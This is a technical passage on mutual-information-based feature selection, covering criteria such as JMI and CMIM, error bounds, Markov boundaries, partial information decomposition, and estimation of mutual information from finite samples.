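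Joint mutual information (JMI), from Yang and Moody in 1999, began as a sum of I(Xₖ,Xⱼ;Y), the information that the candidate and each selected feature have about the label as a pair. Part of each term, I(Xⱼ;Y), is the same for every candidate. Without it, the ranking depends on the average of I(Xₖ;Y|Xⱼ), that is, on how much the candidate would tell someone who knew just one of the selected features. Conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM), which Fleuret published in 2004, takes the minimum instead:

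CMIM score = minⱼ I(Xₖ;Y|Xⱼ)

c adds 0.147 bits for someone who knows only a, and the same for someone who knows only b, so both criteria score it 0.147. Unlike mRMR, they detect that c is useful, but they underestimate its value by almost half because they never condition on a and b together. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026), which uses both as baselines, calls CMIM the more conservative of the two. CMIM never scores a candidate higher than JMI does, because a minimum can't exceed an average.

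Taking the minimum guards well against copies. If any selected feature determines the candidate, CMIM gives the candidate a score of 0, and Macedo and colleagues prove that none of the other approximations they study guarantees this. But the minimum can also miss a useful combination. Macedo and colleagues add two irrelevant features, W and Z, to their (X + Y)² example. All four candidates score 0 at first, so the search may pick W by chance and then X. Adding Y would then determine the class completely, a gain of 1 bit. But Y adds no information about the class when only W is known, so its CMIM score is 0, the same as that of the irrelevant Z. Similarly, an irrelevant coip flip among the selected features would reduce c's score from 0.147 to 0.

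JMI's average tolerates irrelevant features already in the set better, but for the same reason it penalizes copies too little. Suppose the search has selected a, b and two unrelated coin flips, and must now choose between c and an exact copy of a. The copy adds nothing to the full set, but it does add information to b alone or to either coin flip alone, so its average is 0.096 bits. The average for c is only 0.073, so JMI selects the copy. CIFE would correctly choose c, which it scores at 0.294 against 0.028 for the copy. Brown and colleagues nevertheless recommend JMI, mainly because of how it performed on real data, where sums such as CIFE's easily get out of proportion to the relevance.

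None of these scores is guaranteed to select features in the same order as the exact criterion. In *Analysis of Information-Based Nonparametric Variable Selection Criteria*, Łazęcka and Mielniczuk (2020) derived exact formulas for a family of tree-shaped models and found that both CIFE and JMI can depart from that order. The stopping rule also becomes less reliable, because a score of 0 no longer means that a feature adds no information.

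Gao and colleagues propose a different approximation, which selects features to raise a lower bound on I(S;Y). For any rule q that turns the selected features into label probabilities, the average of log [q(y|s) / p(y)] is at most I(S;Y), so q can be chosen to be easy to compute. The bound is an advantage, but the method can still miss a feature entirely. If q treats features as independent within each class, as a naive Bayes classifier does, adding c never changes its prediction and so never raises the bound. Adding c does raise the bound in a second version, built from pairs of features.

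### How information limits the error rate

All of these criteria aim at information, while many users want fewer mistakes. The traditional link between the two is a pair of bounds on the lowest error rate, Pe, that any classifier could reach with the selected features. For a label with two possible values,

H(Pe) ≥ H(Y|S) and Pe ≤ ½ H(Y|S)

where H(Pe) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Pe. The first is Fano's bound, which rules out very low error rates while much uncertainty remains. The second is the Hellman–Raviv bound, which guarantees that the error rate can be low when little uncertainty remains. Selecting more informative features lowers H(Y|S) and so lowers both limits.

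| Features | Uncertainty left (bits) | Fano: at least | Lowest possible error | Hellman–Raviv: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.881 | 30% | 30% | 44% |
| a and b | 0.734 | 21% | 30% | 37% |
| a, b and c | 0.469 | 10% | 10% | 23% |

When b is added to a, the information more than doubles and both bounds on the error rate fall, but the error rate itself stays at 30%. The bounds allow this, and even allow a more informative set to have a higher error rate than a less informative one.

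Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, construct such a case. A doctor can run only one of two tests for a disease that half the patients have. The first test is moderately reliable whether it is positive or negative. The second leaves almost no doubt when it is positive, but that happens for only about 19% of patients, and when it is negative the best guess is wrong 38.5% of the time. The second test provides more information about the disease (0.217 bits against 0.167) but leads to more mistakes (31.4% against 26.5%). This happens because near-certainty in a few cases raises mutual information a lot, while the error rate depends only on whether each guess is right. A doctor who wants to settle some cases completely might still reasonably prefer the second test.

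Such reversals seem to be rare, and their effect on error is usually small. Frénay and colleagues compared a million random pairs of features in each of six artificial problems, and the more informative feature had the higher error rate in 0.2% to 4.6% of pairs. They then ran forward selection thousands of times on three real datasets. The most informative choice failed to minimise errors at 7.8% of steps on handwritten digits, 2.4% on robot navigation and 0.2% on waveforms. In 95% of these failures, its error rate was less than 2 percentage points above that of the best choice. Most failures involved candidates with nearly equal information, and they tended to come early in the search.

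The bounds also guarantee that the more informative set has the lower error rate if its Hellman–Raviv upper bound is below the other set's Fano lower bound. All three bits together meet this condition when compared with a alone, since 23% is below 30%. They don't meet it when compared with a and b, because 23% is above 21%, even though the true error rates are 10% for all three bits and 30% for a and b.

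Both classical bounds are about the total uncertainty left. An analyst deciding what to drop may prefer to know how much worse the predictions could get. Beraha and colleagues supply a bound of this kind, with information measured in nats:

lowest error with S ≤ lowest error with all features + √(2 I(U;Y|S))

For regression with a target that never exceeds B in absolute value, the mean squared error rises by at most 2B² I(U;Y|S). If the discarded features add no information, either bound shows that dropping them does not increase the error. The Hellman–Raviv bound can't show this, because even with the full set of three bits it allows an error rate of 23%, when the true rate is 10%.

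The newer bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the loss grows. Dropping c discards 0.266 bits (0.184 nats), so the bound on the error rate is 0.10 + 0.61 = 71%, which is worse than guessing. In the three-bit example, the newer bound is tighter than the Hellman–Raviv bound only when discarding features loses less than about 0.01 nats.

Beraha and colleagues turn their bound into a stopping rule for backward elimination. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable increase in the error rate. The procedure adds up the information lost with each removal and stops when the total reaches δ²/2. Unlike an arbitrary cut-off on the score, this threshold corresponds to a limit on the increase in error, although the guarantee depends on good estimates of information and on a model flexible enough to use whatever remains. On a wine dataset, a classifier's accuracy was 96% with δ at 0.05, 95%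 with δ at 0.5 and 83% with δ at 1. The rule was very cautious here, since a δ of 1 would allow the classifier to get everything wrong.

### The Markov blanket

The ideal subset would discard no information about the label Y. A set S with I(U;Y|S) = 0 is a Markov blanket of Y, meaning that the other features add no information about Y once the features in S are known. The complete set of features always qualifies, so a label can have many blankets, as *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) points out. The useful target is a blanket that would stop being one if any feature were removed. The strict term for this is a Markov boundary, though some authors also call it a Markov blanket.

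In the three-bit example, the boundary is a, b and c. Adding the noisy copy d to the data doesn't change this, because d has no information about y beyond what a provides. MIM, by contrast, ranks d above c, because d predicts y on its own and c doesn't.

Brown and colleagues connect the Markov boundary with Kohavi and John's older distinction between strong and weak relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information to all the others combined, and weakly relevant if it adds information only to some smaller set of them. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), every Markov boundary contains all the strongly relevant features and no irrelevant ones. Whether it contains weakly relevant ones depends on whether the boundary is unique.

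The boundary is unique if the intersection property holds. Suppose that two groups of features each add nothing once the other group and some further set S are known. The property requires that the two groups together then add nothing to S. *High-dimensional Statistical Inference and Variable Selection Using Sufficient Dimension Association* (2024) cites a general result that the property holds when the variables have a positive and continuous joint density, which roughly means that no combination of values is impossible. When the property holds, the boundary consists of exactly the strongly relevant features.

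Exact duplicates violate the property. If the data include a perfect copy of a, neither adds anything to the other, but dropping both loses information. This creates two boundaries, one with a and one with the copy. Neither a nor its copy is then strongly relevant, and if every feature had a perfect duplicate, no feature would be. The noisy copy d doesn't cause this problem, because its errors, however rare, make a strictly better. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) notes that other deterministic relations between variables can also break uniqueness. Features outside one boundary therefore aren't necessarily unimportant, since a different boundary might include some of them.

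A Bayesian network has an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) gives the standard result that, when such a network describes the data, the boundary consists of the label's parents, its children and its children's other parents, known as spouses. If the label is whether someone has a cold, sneezing could be a child and hay fever a spouse. Hay fever may be unrelated to colds in general, but among people who sneeze, those with hay fever are less likely to have a cold. If the arrows represent causes, the boundary includes causes of the label, its effects and other causes of those effects. The features needed for prediction may therefore not be the ones to change if the goal is to prevent the outcome.

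This picture requires the data to be faithful to the network, meaning that the only independences are those that the arrows imply. Under the same condition, the IAMB algorithm finds the boundary using the same forward and backward steps that Brown and colleagues derived. The three-bit example isn't faithful, because c and y are independent but the natural network, with arrows from a, b and c to y, doesn't imply this. Forward selection with the exact score still succeeds, because it selects a first, which makes c informative. With exclusive-or, forward selection selects nothing, although the boundary contains both inputs.

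## Information that features share, and information they carry only together

Exact copies and exclusive-or inputs cause opposite problems when each feature gets a single importance score. Suppose the three-bit data also include an exact copy of a. Then a and its copy are each informative alone, but neither adds anything once the other is known. Feature c is uninformative alone but adds 0.266 bits to a and b. A score based on each feature alone therefore ranks a and its copy above c, while a score based on what each feature adds to all the others ranks c above them. Someone who sees only one number per feature can't tell which of the two quantities it measures.

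When features are merely correlated, an importance score can rank features that have no effect on the target above its real causes. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated a target that was the sum of two features plus noise, and added three features that had no effect on it. The two real causes had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with each of the other three features. A random forest's standard importance score, averaged over 1,000 runs, was highest for the features with no effect. Each of these is strongly correlated with both causes, so its correlation with the target is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for a real cause.

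### Interaction information

Interaction information is the information two features give together minus what each gives alone:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y|X₂) − I(X₁;Y)

This is Krishnamoorthy's score for pairs of features, which was 0.147 bits for a and c. For a and its copy, which repeat each other, it is −0.119 bits. (Some authors use the opposite sign.)

Interaction information is the difference between synergy and redundancy, so the two can cancel. Suppose the target consists of two independent coin flips. In one dataset, the first feature is the first flip and the second feature is the second flip. In another, both features contain the first flip, and each also contains a random-looking bit. The exclusive-or of these two bits is the second flip. In both datasets, each feature gives 1 bit about the target alone and the pair gives 2 bits, so the interaction information is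 0. But in the second dataset, the features share one bit and give the other only in combination.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate these effects. It splits the information that two features give about a target into a part unique to each feature, a redundant part that either one provides, and a synergistic part that only the pair provides:

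I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁
I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂
I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Subtracting the first two lines from the third shows that interaction information is the synergistic part minus the redundant part.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary information theory doesn't settle the split. Some pairs are easy anyway, as long as no part can be negative. Since c has no information about y, it has none to share with a, and the rest follows by subtraction. For a and b, the answer depends on the definition of redundancy:

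| Pair | Definition | Unique to first | Unique to second | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | any without negative parts | 0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 |
| a and its copy | any without negative parts | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |
| a and b | minimum, or BROJA | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| a and b | Gács–Körner | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.028 |

The minimum definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two features' mutual informations with the target. As *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* acknowledges, this can treat equal amounts of information as the same information. BROJA, named after its five inventors' initials, defines unique information first, as the smallest value of I(X₁;Y|X₂) across all joint distributions that preserve each feature's own relationship with the target. Because a and b each match y 70% of the time,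 one of these distributions makes them identical, so neither has unique information. The Gács–Körner definition counts only what one could work out with certainty from either feature alone, which is nothing for two independent coin flips.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on the best. Much of the dispute goes back to the case of a target that copies two independent coin flips. Williams and Beer's measure gives the flips 1 bit of redundancy, because each provides the same amount of information about every value of the target. Critics reply that the flips provide different information, so the redundancy should be 0.

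That reply leads to a contradiction with three features. Let the third be the exclusive-or of the first two, and let the target record all three. Any two of the features are independent and determine the whole target, so by the critics' rule they share nothing. Each feature then contributes a separate bit, for a total of 3 bits, but the target contains only 2. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up the critics' rule, the ban on negative parts, or the principle that renaming the target's values changes nothing.

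Measures that allow negative parts can also give odd results. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) cites one that gives the two inputs of an exclusive-or a redundancy of −0.585 bits, although neither input on its own has any information about the output. Such a measure need not give 0 for a and c either.

The choice of definition matters most to someone who uses the parts to choose features. An analyst who learns that all of a's individual information is redundant with b's might drop b, which would lose 0.147 bits. Under the Gács–Körner definition, the two features have nothing in common. The loss is the same under both definitions, because a feature's unique and synergistic parts add up to its conditional mutual information under any definition.

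Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, use this fact to define a candidate's relevance as its unique and synergistic information with respect to the features already selected, and its redundancy as the information it shares with them. Relevance is then I(Xₖ;Y|S), the same score that Brown and colleagues derived from likelihood, so the decomposition explains why that score works but doesn't supply a new one. It also shows the flaw in ranking features by I(Xₖ;Y), which includes the redundant information and leaves out the synergistic information.

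In one example, the target depends on a hidden signal. The first feature is that signal plus measurement noise, the second is a poorer version of the signal, and the third is the noise itself. The noise alone reveals nothing about the target, but subtracting it from the first feature recovers the signal. Forward selection with the conditional score chose the first feature and then the noise. It left out the second feature because the plentiful information it had about the target was already available from the other two.

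The first step can still fail, as it does with exclusive-or. Wollstadt and colleagues tested the task of identifying which of two nested spheres a point lay on. None of the point's three coordinates provided significant information alone, but each did when at least one of the others was known.

### Three numbers for each feature

A full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable, growing from 4 parts with two features to over 7 million with six. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, settle for three numbers per feature. Their method, PIDF, uses interaction information and so needs no definition of redundancy, despite its name. For a feature F, it reports

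- the mutual information between F and the target;
- feature-wise synergy, the largest interaction information between F and any subset of the other features;
- feature-wise redundancy, which is the feature-wise synergy minus the interaction information between F and all the other features together.

The first two numbers add up to the most that F could add to any set of other features. Subtracting the third leaves what F adds to all of them. With a perfect copy of a in the three-bit data, the values in bits are:

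| Feature | Mutual information | Synergy | Redundancy | Added to all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, and likewise its copy | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0 |
| b | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.266 |
| c | 0 | 0.266 | 0 | 0.266 |

A reader can see from this that a is as useful as b but replaceable, and that c is useful only in company.

Checking every subset would take too long, so PIDF goes through the other features one at a time, starting with those that have the most mutual information with F. At each step it measures how much F adds to the remaining set when the feature being checked is included and when it is left out. If F adds less when that feature is included, PIDF records the difference as redundancy and removes the feature. The features that remain are the ones F works best with. Because estimates fluctuate, the team repeated each one five times and removed a feature only when they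 were 95% certain that it was redundant.

To select a subset, PIDF first keeps every feature that adds information to all the others. It then ranks the remaining features by the most information they could add and goes down the list, accepting each feature unless it has mutual information with one already selected. In a dataset where two of three equally informative features are identical, this rule keeps the distinct feature and one of the two identical ones.

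The rule can also discard useful information. Suppose a dataset records height twice and weight once, and both quantities matter. PIDF keeps weight because it adds information to the two height columns. Neither height column adds anything to the other, and both are correlated with weight, so PIDF rejects both and loses height.

PIDF's shortcut also assumes that other features together give no more information about F than the sum of what each gives alone. This assumption fails when the target equals F and F is the exclusive-or of two other features. No two of the three features are correlated, so PIDF keeps all three when F would be enough. One of the team's test sets violates the assumption more mildly, with F as the sum of two coin flips. Each flip gives 0.5 bits about F and the two together give 1.5, but PIDF still made the right choice.

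PIDF selected the right subset on all eight synthetic datasets, which had two to six features each. TERC, an earlier method of Westphal's, succeeded on seven, and Wollstadt and colleagues' forward selection succeeded on five, failing on the three where no feature was informative alone. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled, succeeded on three. Westphal and colleagues designed three of the eight datasets to expose weaknesses in existing methods, so these results probably overstate PIDF's advantage.

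The results on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer. For California house prices, longitude and latitude showed synergy, and distance from the ocean was redundant only with longitude, which is plausible for a coast that runs roughly north to south. In a breast cancer dataset, among ten genes with known links to cancer, CDK6 had synergy with several others. CDK6 regulates other genes and can become overactive in cancer cells, so its level may be informative only in comparison with theirs. This explanation fits the known biology, but the team proposed it after seeing the result.

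The neuroscience data came from a culture of neurons recorded on eight days over about a month. For groups of ten electrodes, Westphal and colleagues used the activity of nine to predict whether the tenth would register a spike at the next time step. Average redundancy rose and then fell, while synergy and mutual information gradually increased. The team suggests that neurons first connect at random and later lose the connections that don't fire in sync. The data come from a single culture, so they illustrate the method more than they provide evidence about how neurons develop.

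PIDF is also slow. Datasets with six features and 1,000 cases took 45 minutes on graphics processors, and the running time grows with the square of the number of features. A faster version takes about a tenth of the time but gives only relative values.

### Scoring a feature against its neighbours

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, return to a single number but adjust it for correlated features. Their score explains a model's output Q, not the real label. For each feature F, the method picks a small neighbourhood N of features that depend strongly on F, and computes

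score = 2U / (U + J), where U = I(Q;F|N) and J = I(Q;F,N)

U is the information F adds to its neighbours, and J is the information in F and its neighbours together. J equals U plus the neighbours' own information, so the score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when F adds nothing, and 1 when F adds something and the neighbours have no information of their own.

Consider a model that outputs a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Its output matches a three times in four, which gives a 0.189 bits of information about it. The score for a depends heavily on the company it keeps, though the model never changes:

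| The only neighbour of a | Score of a |
|---|---|
| an unrelated coin flip | 1 |
| a copy with 10% errors | 0.54 |
| a copy with 1% errors | 0.08 |
| a perfect copy | 0 |

The score is a proportion, so it doesn't measure the amount of information. A feature with 0.001 bits and uninformative neighbours scores 1, while one that adds 0.5 bits to the 0.5 bits its neighbours already provide scores only 0.67. Sengupta and colleagues warn that a common range from 0 to 1 doesn't make scores comparable between datasets.

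Control-flow features are also difficult for the method. If the only neighbour of c is an unrelated coin flip, c scores 0, but if the neighbour is a, c scores 0.77. The method selects neighbours from features that depend on c. Since a and b are both independent of c, nothing in the method favours choosing either.

The method's main guarantee is that, with high probability, the proportion of feature pairs ranked in the wrong order is at most 16Mδ/c₀. Here δ is the largest error in the estimated information values, c₀ is a minimum for U + J, and M measures how closely the true scores crowd together. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, M is about 2. With M at 2, c₀ at 0.5 bits and errors of up to 0.01 bits, the bound is 64%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a random order. Reducing the largest error to 0.001 bits would lower the bound to 6.4%.

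The theorem takes each neighbourhood as given, and the procedure that chooses neighbourhoods has no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that no two features whose U + J reaches c₀ have exactly tied scores. Two perfect copies that are each other's neighbours both score 0, so the ranking guarantee doesn't cover them, even though the score is best suited to this case. In experiments, the score's clearest advantage came when the team added near-duplicates to synthetic data. On real data, including a human-activity benchmark with 561 features, the comparison with Shapley-based and other scores was mixed.

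### Is zero the right score for a duplicate?

The score of 0 for each copy of *a* means that an analyst can stop collecting either copy without losing information, but not both. Deleting every feature with a score of 0 at once would remove both copies and lose 0.266 bits. Wollstadt and colleagues avoid this by removing one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal.

If two features are identical, each has a conditional mutual information of 0 with the outcome given the other. This is misleading for someone trying to learn what is related to the outcome. In an example from the symptom-network study, the target copies a variable half the time, and the data record that variable in two identical columns. A network based on conditional mutual information shows no link between either column and the target.

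Real questionnaires can come close to this. The same study analysed a depression questionnaire completed by 154,291 people in the UK Biobank and 24,292 Chinese students. When it measured the information that one symptom and a summary of the others gave about a third symptom, only 6 to 9% was synergy. Most of the rest was redundant or came from the other symptoms alone. The questionnaire's items all measure the severity of one condition, so a low conditional score for a symptom such as fatigue wouldn't mean that it has little to do with depression. The study used the minimum definition, which tends to overstate redundancy, but ranking links by their share of synergy gave much the same order under four other definitions.

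One alternative is to split the credit, as Shapley values do. If a and its copy are the only features, each gets 0.059 bits. But then each copy looks less important as more are added, and ten copies of a strong feature could all rank below a weak one. Another alternative is to give each copy the full 0.119 bits. Westphal and colleagues object that this hides that one copy is disposable, so PIDF reports redundancy separately.

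The simplest way to handle exact copies is to score them as a group. The two copies of feature a then provide 0.119 bits alone and add 0.266 bits to b and c, the same values as a had before duplication. Near-copies are harder to group because someone has to choose a similarity threshold, so it is safer to report both what each feature provides alone and what it adds to the rest. Neither approach can show which of two identical columns a model uses, because both have the same statistical relationship with its output.

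## Estimating mutual information from finite data, and how stable the chosen subset is

The figures for the three-bit example so far come from its known probabilities. With real data, an analyst must estimate these quantities from a sample. Estimation errors can be large enough that a useless feature ranks above a useful one, and they can change which subset a method selects from one sample to the next.

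### Why counting overestimates information

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, replaces each probability in the formula with its observed frequency, and on average the result is too high. Suppose a feature has 100 possible values and is unrelated to a binary label, and there are 1,000 cases, about ten per value. Few of these groups of ten will split exactly five to five between the two labels. If one splits seven to three by chance, the formula uses 70% as the true probability, so seeing that value appears to provide 0.119 bits of information about the label. A chance imbalance in either direction counts as information, so the errors can't cancel out.

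Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the bias. With N cases, the plug-in estimate of a variable's entropy is too low by about (m − 1)/2N nats, where m is the number of values the variable can take. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the last term is the most severely underestimated because the pair has the most possible values. The net effect is

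bias ≈ (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of values. For the irrelevant feature with 100 values, this comes to 99/1,386, or about 0.07 bits. That is nearly as much as the 0.075 bits of real information in d, the noisy copy of a. For an irrelevant binary feature, the bias is only 0.0007 bits.

An analyst can subtract the bias, but Bâ proves that in large samples this leaves the variance of the estimate unchanged. The variance also depends on the number of values. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives the standard deviation for unrelated variables as √(d/2)/N nats, where d = (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1). In this example it is 0.010 bits for the feature with 100 values and 0.001 bits for a binary one. Ranking by corrected scores would put the 100-value feature scoring 0.015 bits above a binary feature scoring 0.010 bits, even though the first score could easily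 be chance and the second would be strong evidence of dependence.

Steck proposes ranking by √(2NÎ) − √d instead, where Î is the uncorrected estimate in nats. This gives 1.0 for the first feature and 2.9 for the second. As the sample grows, the correction for the number of values matters less, so two features with the same real information get nearly the same score.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test can identify irrelevant features without a formula for the bias. The analyst shuffles the labels at random, which destroys any real relationship but keeps the number of distinct values and the sample size, and then estimates the mutual information again. A few tens or hundreds of shuffles are enough, according to *Resampling methods for parameter-free and robust feature selection with mutual information* (François, Rossi and colleagues, 2007). The p-value is the share of shuffled estimates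 higher than the original.

Suppose the feature with 100 values has an estimate of 0.07 bits and a binary feature has 0.02. After shuffling, the first feature's estimates average about 0.07 bits and mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.09, so its original estimate is typical of chance. Fewer than one in twenty of the binary feature's shuffled estimates exceed 0.003 bits, so its 0.02 bits almost certainly reflect a real dependence.

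Feature c would fail the test if tested alone, because c by itself has no information about y. To test what c adds to a and b, the analyst should shuffle only c and leave a, b and the labels in place. Testing many features also produces false positives. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level, and a search that picks the highest score is likely to select one of them.

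### Why the estimates get worse as the set grows

Estimating the exact score I(Xₖ;Y|S) requires dividing the cases among all combinations of the selected features' values, and the estimate's bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of combinations. With 1,000 cases and binary features, an irrelevant candidate appears to add about 0.001 bits of information about Y when one feature is already selected, 0.02 bits when five are, and 0.09 bits when seven are.

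When still more features are selected, the error reverses. Once nearly every case has its own combination of values, the selected features appear to determine the label completely, and every remaining candidate scores 0. Brown and colleagues had this problem when they applied the exact score to GISETTE, a handwriting dataset with 5,000 features. Even with 6,000 training cases, the search could select only 13 features before all the others looked equally irrelevant.

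JMI and CMIM largely avoid both errors because, with binary variables, each of their terms needs only eight frequencies, no matter how many features the search has selected. The exact score would be better with only three binary features, since JMI and CMIM undervalue c, but it would be useless on most datasets with twenty.

### Nearest neighbours

Counting fails for a continuous feature such as blood pressure, because hardly any exact value occurs twice. Analysts often divide the range into bins, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins. *Estimating Mutual Information* introduced the main alternative, called KSG after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It uses the fact that if x and y are related, cases with similar values of x tend to have similar values of y.

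For each case, KSG finds the distance to the k-th nearest other case, where the distance between two cases is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y. It then counts how many cases lie within that distance in x alone (nₓ) and in y alone (nᵧ). The estimate, in nats, is

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 1,000 cases and k = 3, if every case has about 50 neighbours within the distance in x and 50 in y, the estimate is about 0. If there are only 25 in each, the cases that are close in x are largely the same ones that are close in y, and the estimate is 1.35 nats, or 1.95 bits.

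In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found that the average estimate for unrelated variables was 0 with every distribution they tried, though they had no proof that this always holds. KSG therefore seems to avoid the bias that counting has, but the user has to choose k. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (Verleysen, Rossi and François, 2009) explains that a larger k increases the bias of the estimate and reduces its variance.

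The choice of k can change the selected subset. François and colleagues simulated 100 cases with ten features, five of which affected the target. For some values of k, irrelevant features scored higher than relevant ones. With k at 5, 7 or 9, forward selection picked an irrelevant feature before it had found all five relevant ones. True mutual information never falls when a feature is added, but the estimates did. Stopping at the highest estimate gave the right subset only for k = 1, 3 and 6. They propose choosing k by resampling and using a permutation test to decide when to stop adding features.

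Bootstrap resampling makes KSG estimates far too high, because it draws cases with replacement and so produces many duplicates. A case's nearest neighbour may then be its own copy, which matches it exactly in both x and y. François and colleagues instead leave out one part of the data at a time.

### Neural estimators and the limit on guarantees

*MINE* (2018) introduced a method that trains a neural network T to score pairs of x and y, using the inequality

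I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The bound increases when the network gives high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs whose y comes from a different case. The best T is the pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. For a and y in the three-bit example, this is log₂ 1.4 when they match and log₂ 0.6 when they don't. The average over real pairs is 0.7 × 0.485 − 0.3 × 0.737 = 0.119 bits, and the second term is 0, so the bound equals the true value.

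The second term is hard to estimate when the mutual information is large, because a few very rare shuffled pairs can dominate an average of exponentials, and a sample may contain none of them. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can avoid this problem. Suppose a method takes N cases and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then, for N of at least 50, that number will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability 96%.

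The proof relies on the fact that a small sample can't distinguish a variable with unlimited possible values from one with only on the order of N² rare values, because neither is likely to produce the same rare value twice. The second variable has an entropy of at most roughly 2 ln N, and a guarantee for every distribution has to hold for that one too. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem from *MINE*, which stated that a moderate number of cases was enough for accurate estimates.

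This limit hardly matters when selecting features to predict a class. With 1,000 cases it is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, while a binary label has at most 1 bit of entropy. It matters when comparing two images or two long recordings, which can share hundreds of bits. There, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting, which gives up the guarantee. With a binary label, the same idea amounts to training a classifier and subtracting its loss on held-out data from the label's entropy.

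### Two neural methods tested on feature selection

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) replace the formula with a network that takes a whole dataset as input and predicts the mutual information. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets whose mutual information was known, each with 10 to 500 cases and 2 to 32 dimensions. On types of distribution not in the training data, its mean squared error with 10 to 100 cases was 8.0, compared with 37 for KSG and about 7,100 for MINE.

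More data helped only on familiar distributions, where the mean squared error fell from 3.1 with 10 to 100 cases to 0.28 with 300 to 500. On unfamiliar distributions, it was 8.8 with 300 to 500 cases, which means typical errors of about 3 on a scale where the true values ran from 0 to 40. These averages are hard to apply to feature selection, where an analyst may need to distinguish 0.02 bits from 0.

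Gritsai and colleagues therefore also tested selection directly. They generated 32 independent, normally distributed features, two of which determined the outcome, and repeated the test with three noise levels and 20 random seeds. MIST separated the two informative features from the rest better than KSG and MINE at every sample size, especially the smallest. But the outcome was the sum of the two features, so ordinary correlation would have worked well too. The test also included neither duplicates nor features like c. MIST failed a separate check that two independent copies of a dataset together have twice the information of one, which is a concern for forward selection because it compares sets of different sizes.

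Muvunza, Kraev and colleagues (2025), in *MINERVA*, tackle features that matter only in combination. MINERVA multiplies each feature by a weight, feeds the results to a network like MINE's, and minimises

loss = −Î(weighted features; Y) + c₁ ‖p‖₁/‖p‖₂ + c₂ (‖p‖₂ − L)²

Here p is the list of weights, ‖p‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is lowest when only one weight is non-zero, so minimizing it pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards 0. The last term keeps the overall size of the weights near a target L. The network first trains with every weight at 1, so it can learn how the features work together before the penalties remove any.

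In the first test, the label was 1 when two particular features out of 30 were equal, so neither was informative alone. With 50,000 cases, MINERVA selected exactly those two, as did FOCI, a method based on conditional dependence. The other five methods kept all 30.

The second test closely resembles the three-bit example. The target followed one formula when two discrete features were equal and another when they weren't, and ten of the 40 features mattered. MINERVA found all ten. Boruta, which is based on random forests, and HSIC lasso, a nonlinear relative of the lasso, each found the eight continuous features in the formulas but missed the two discrete features. On held-out data, a gradient-boosting model explained 85% of the target's variance with MINERVA's ten features, 80% with all 40, and 70% with the features chosen by either Boruta or HSIC lasso.

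The advantage disappeared on real data, where selecting features did not improve the predictions. The dataset had 214 features and 3 million transactions, 0.1% of them fraudulent. Muvunza and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events, and got 0.750 with all the features, 0.746 with the 160 that MINERVA selected, and 0.736 with 90 under a stronger penalty. Someone who has to inspect the model may well accept the loss in exchange for the smaller set. Both synthetic tests also had far more cases than many medical or biological datasets do.

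### Measuring stability

The stability of a selection method is how similar its chosen subsets are when the data change slightly. Simply counting shared features is misleading, because two subsets of 10 out of 12 features must share at least 8. Kuncheva's index, from 2007, corrects for chance:

index = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

where n is the number of available features, k is the size of each subset and r is the number of features they share. It is 1 for identical subsets and averages 0 for subsets chosen at random. Two subsets of 10 that share 8 features score −0.2 if there were 12 to choose from and 0.80 if there were 1,000.

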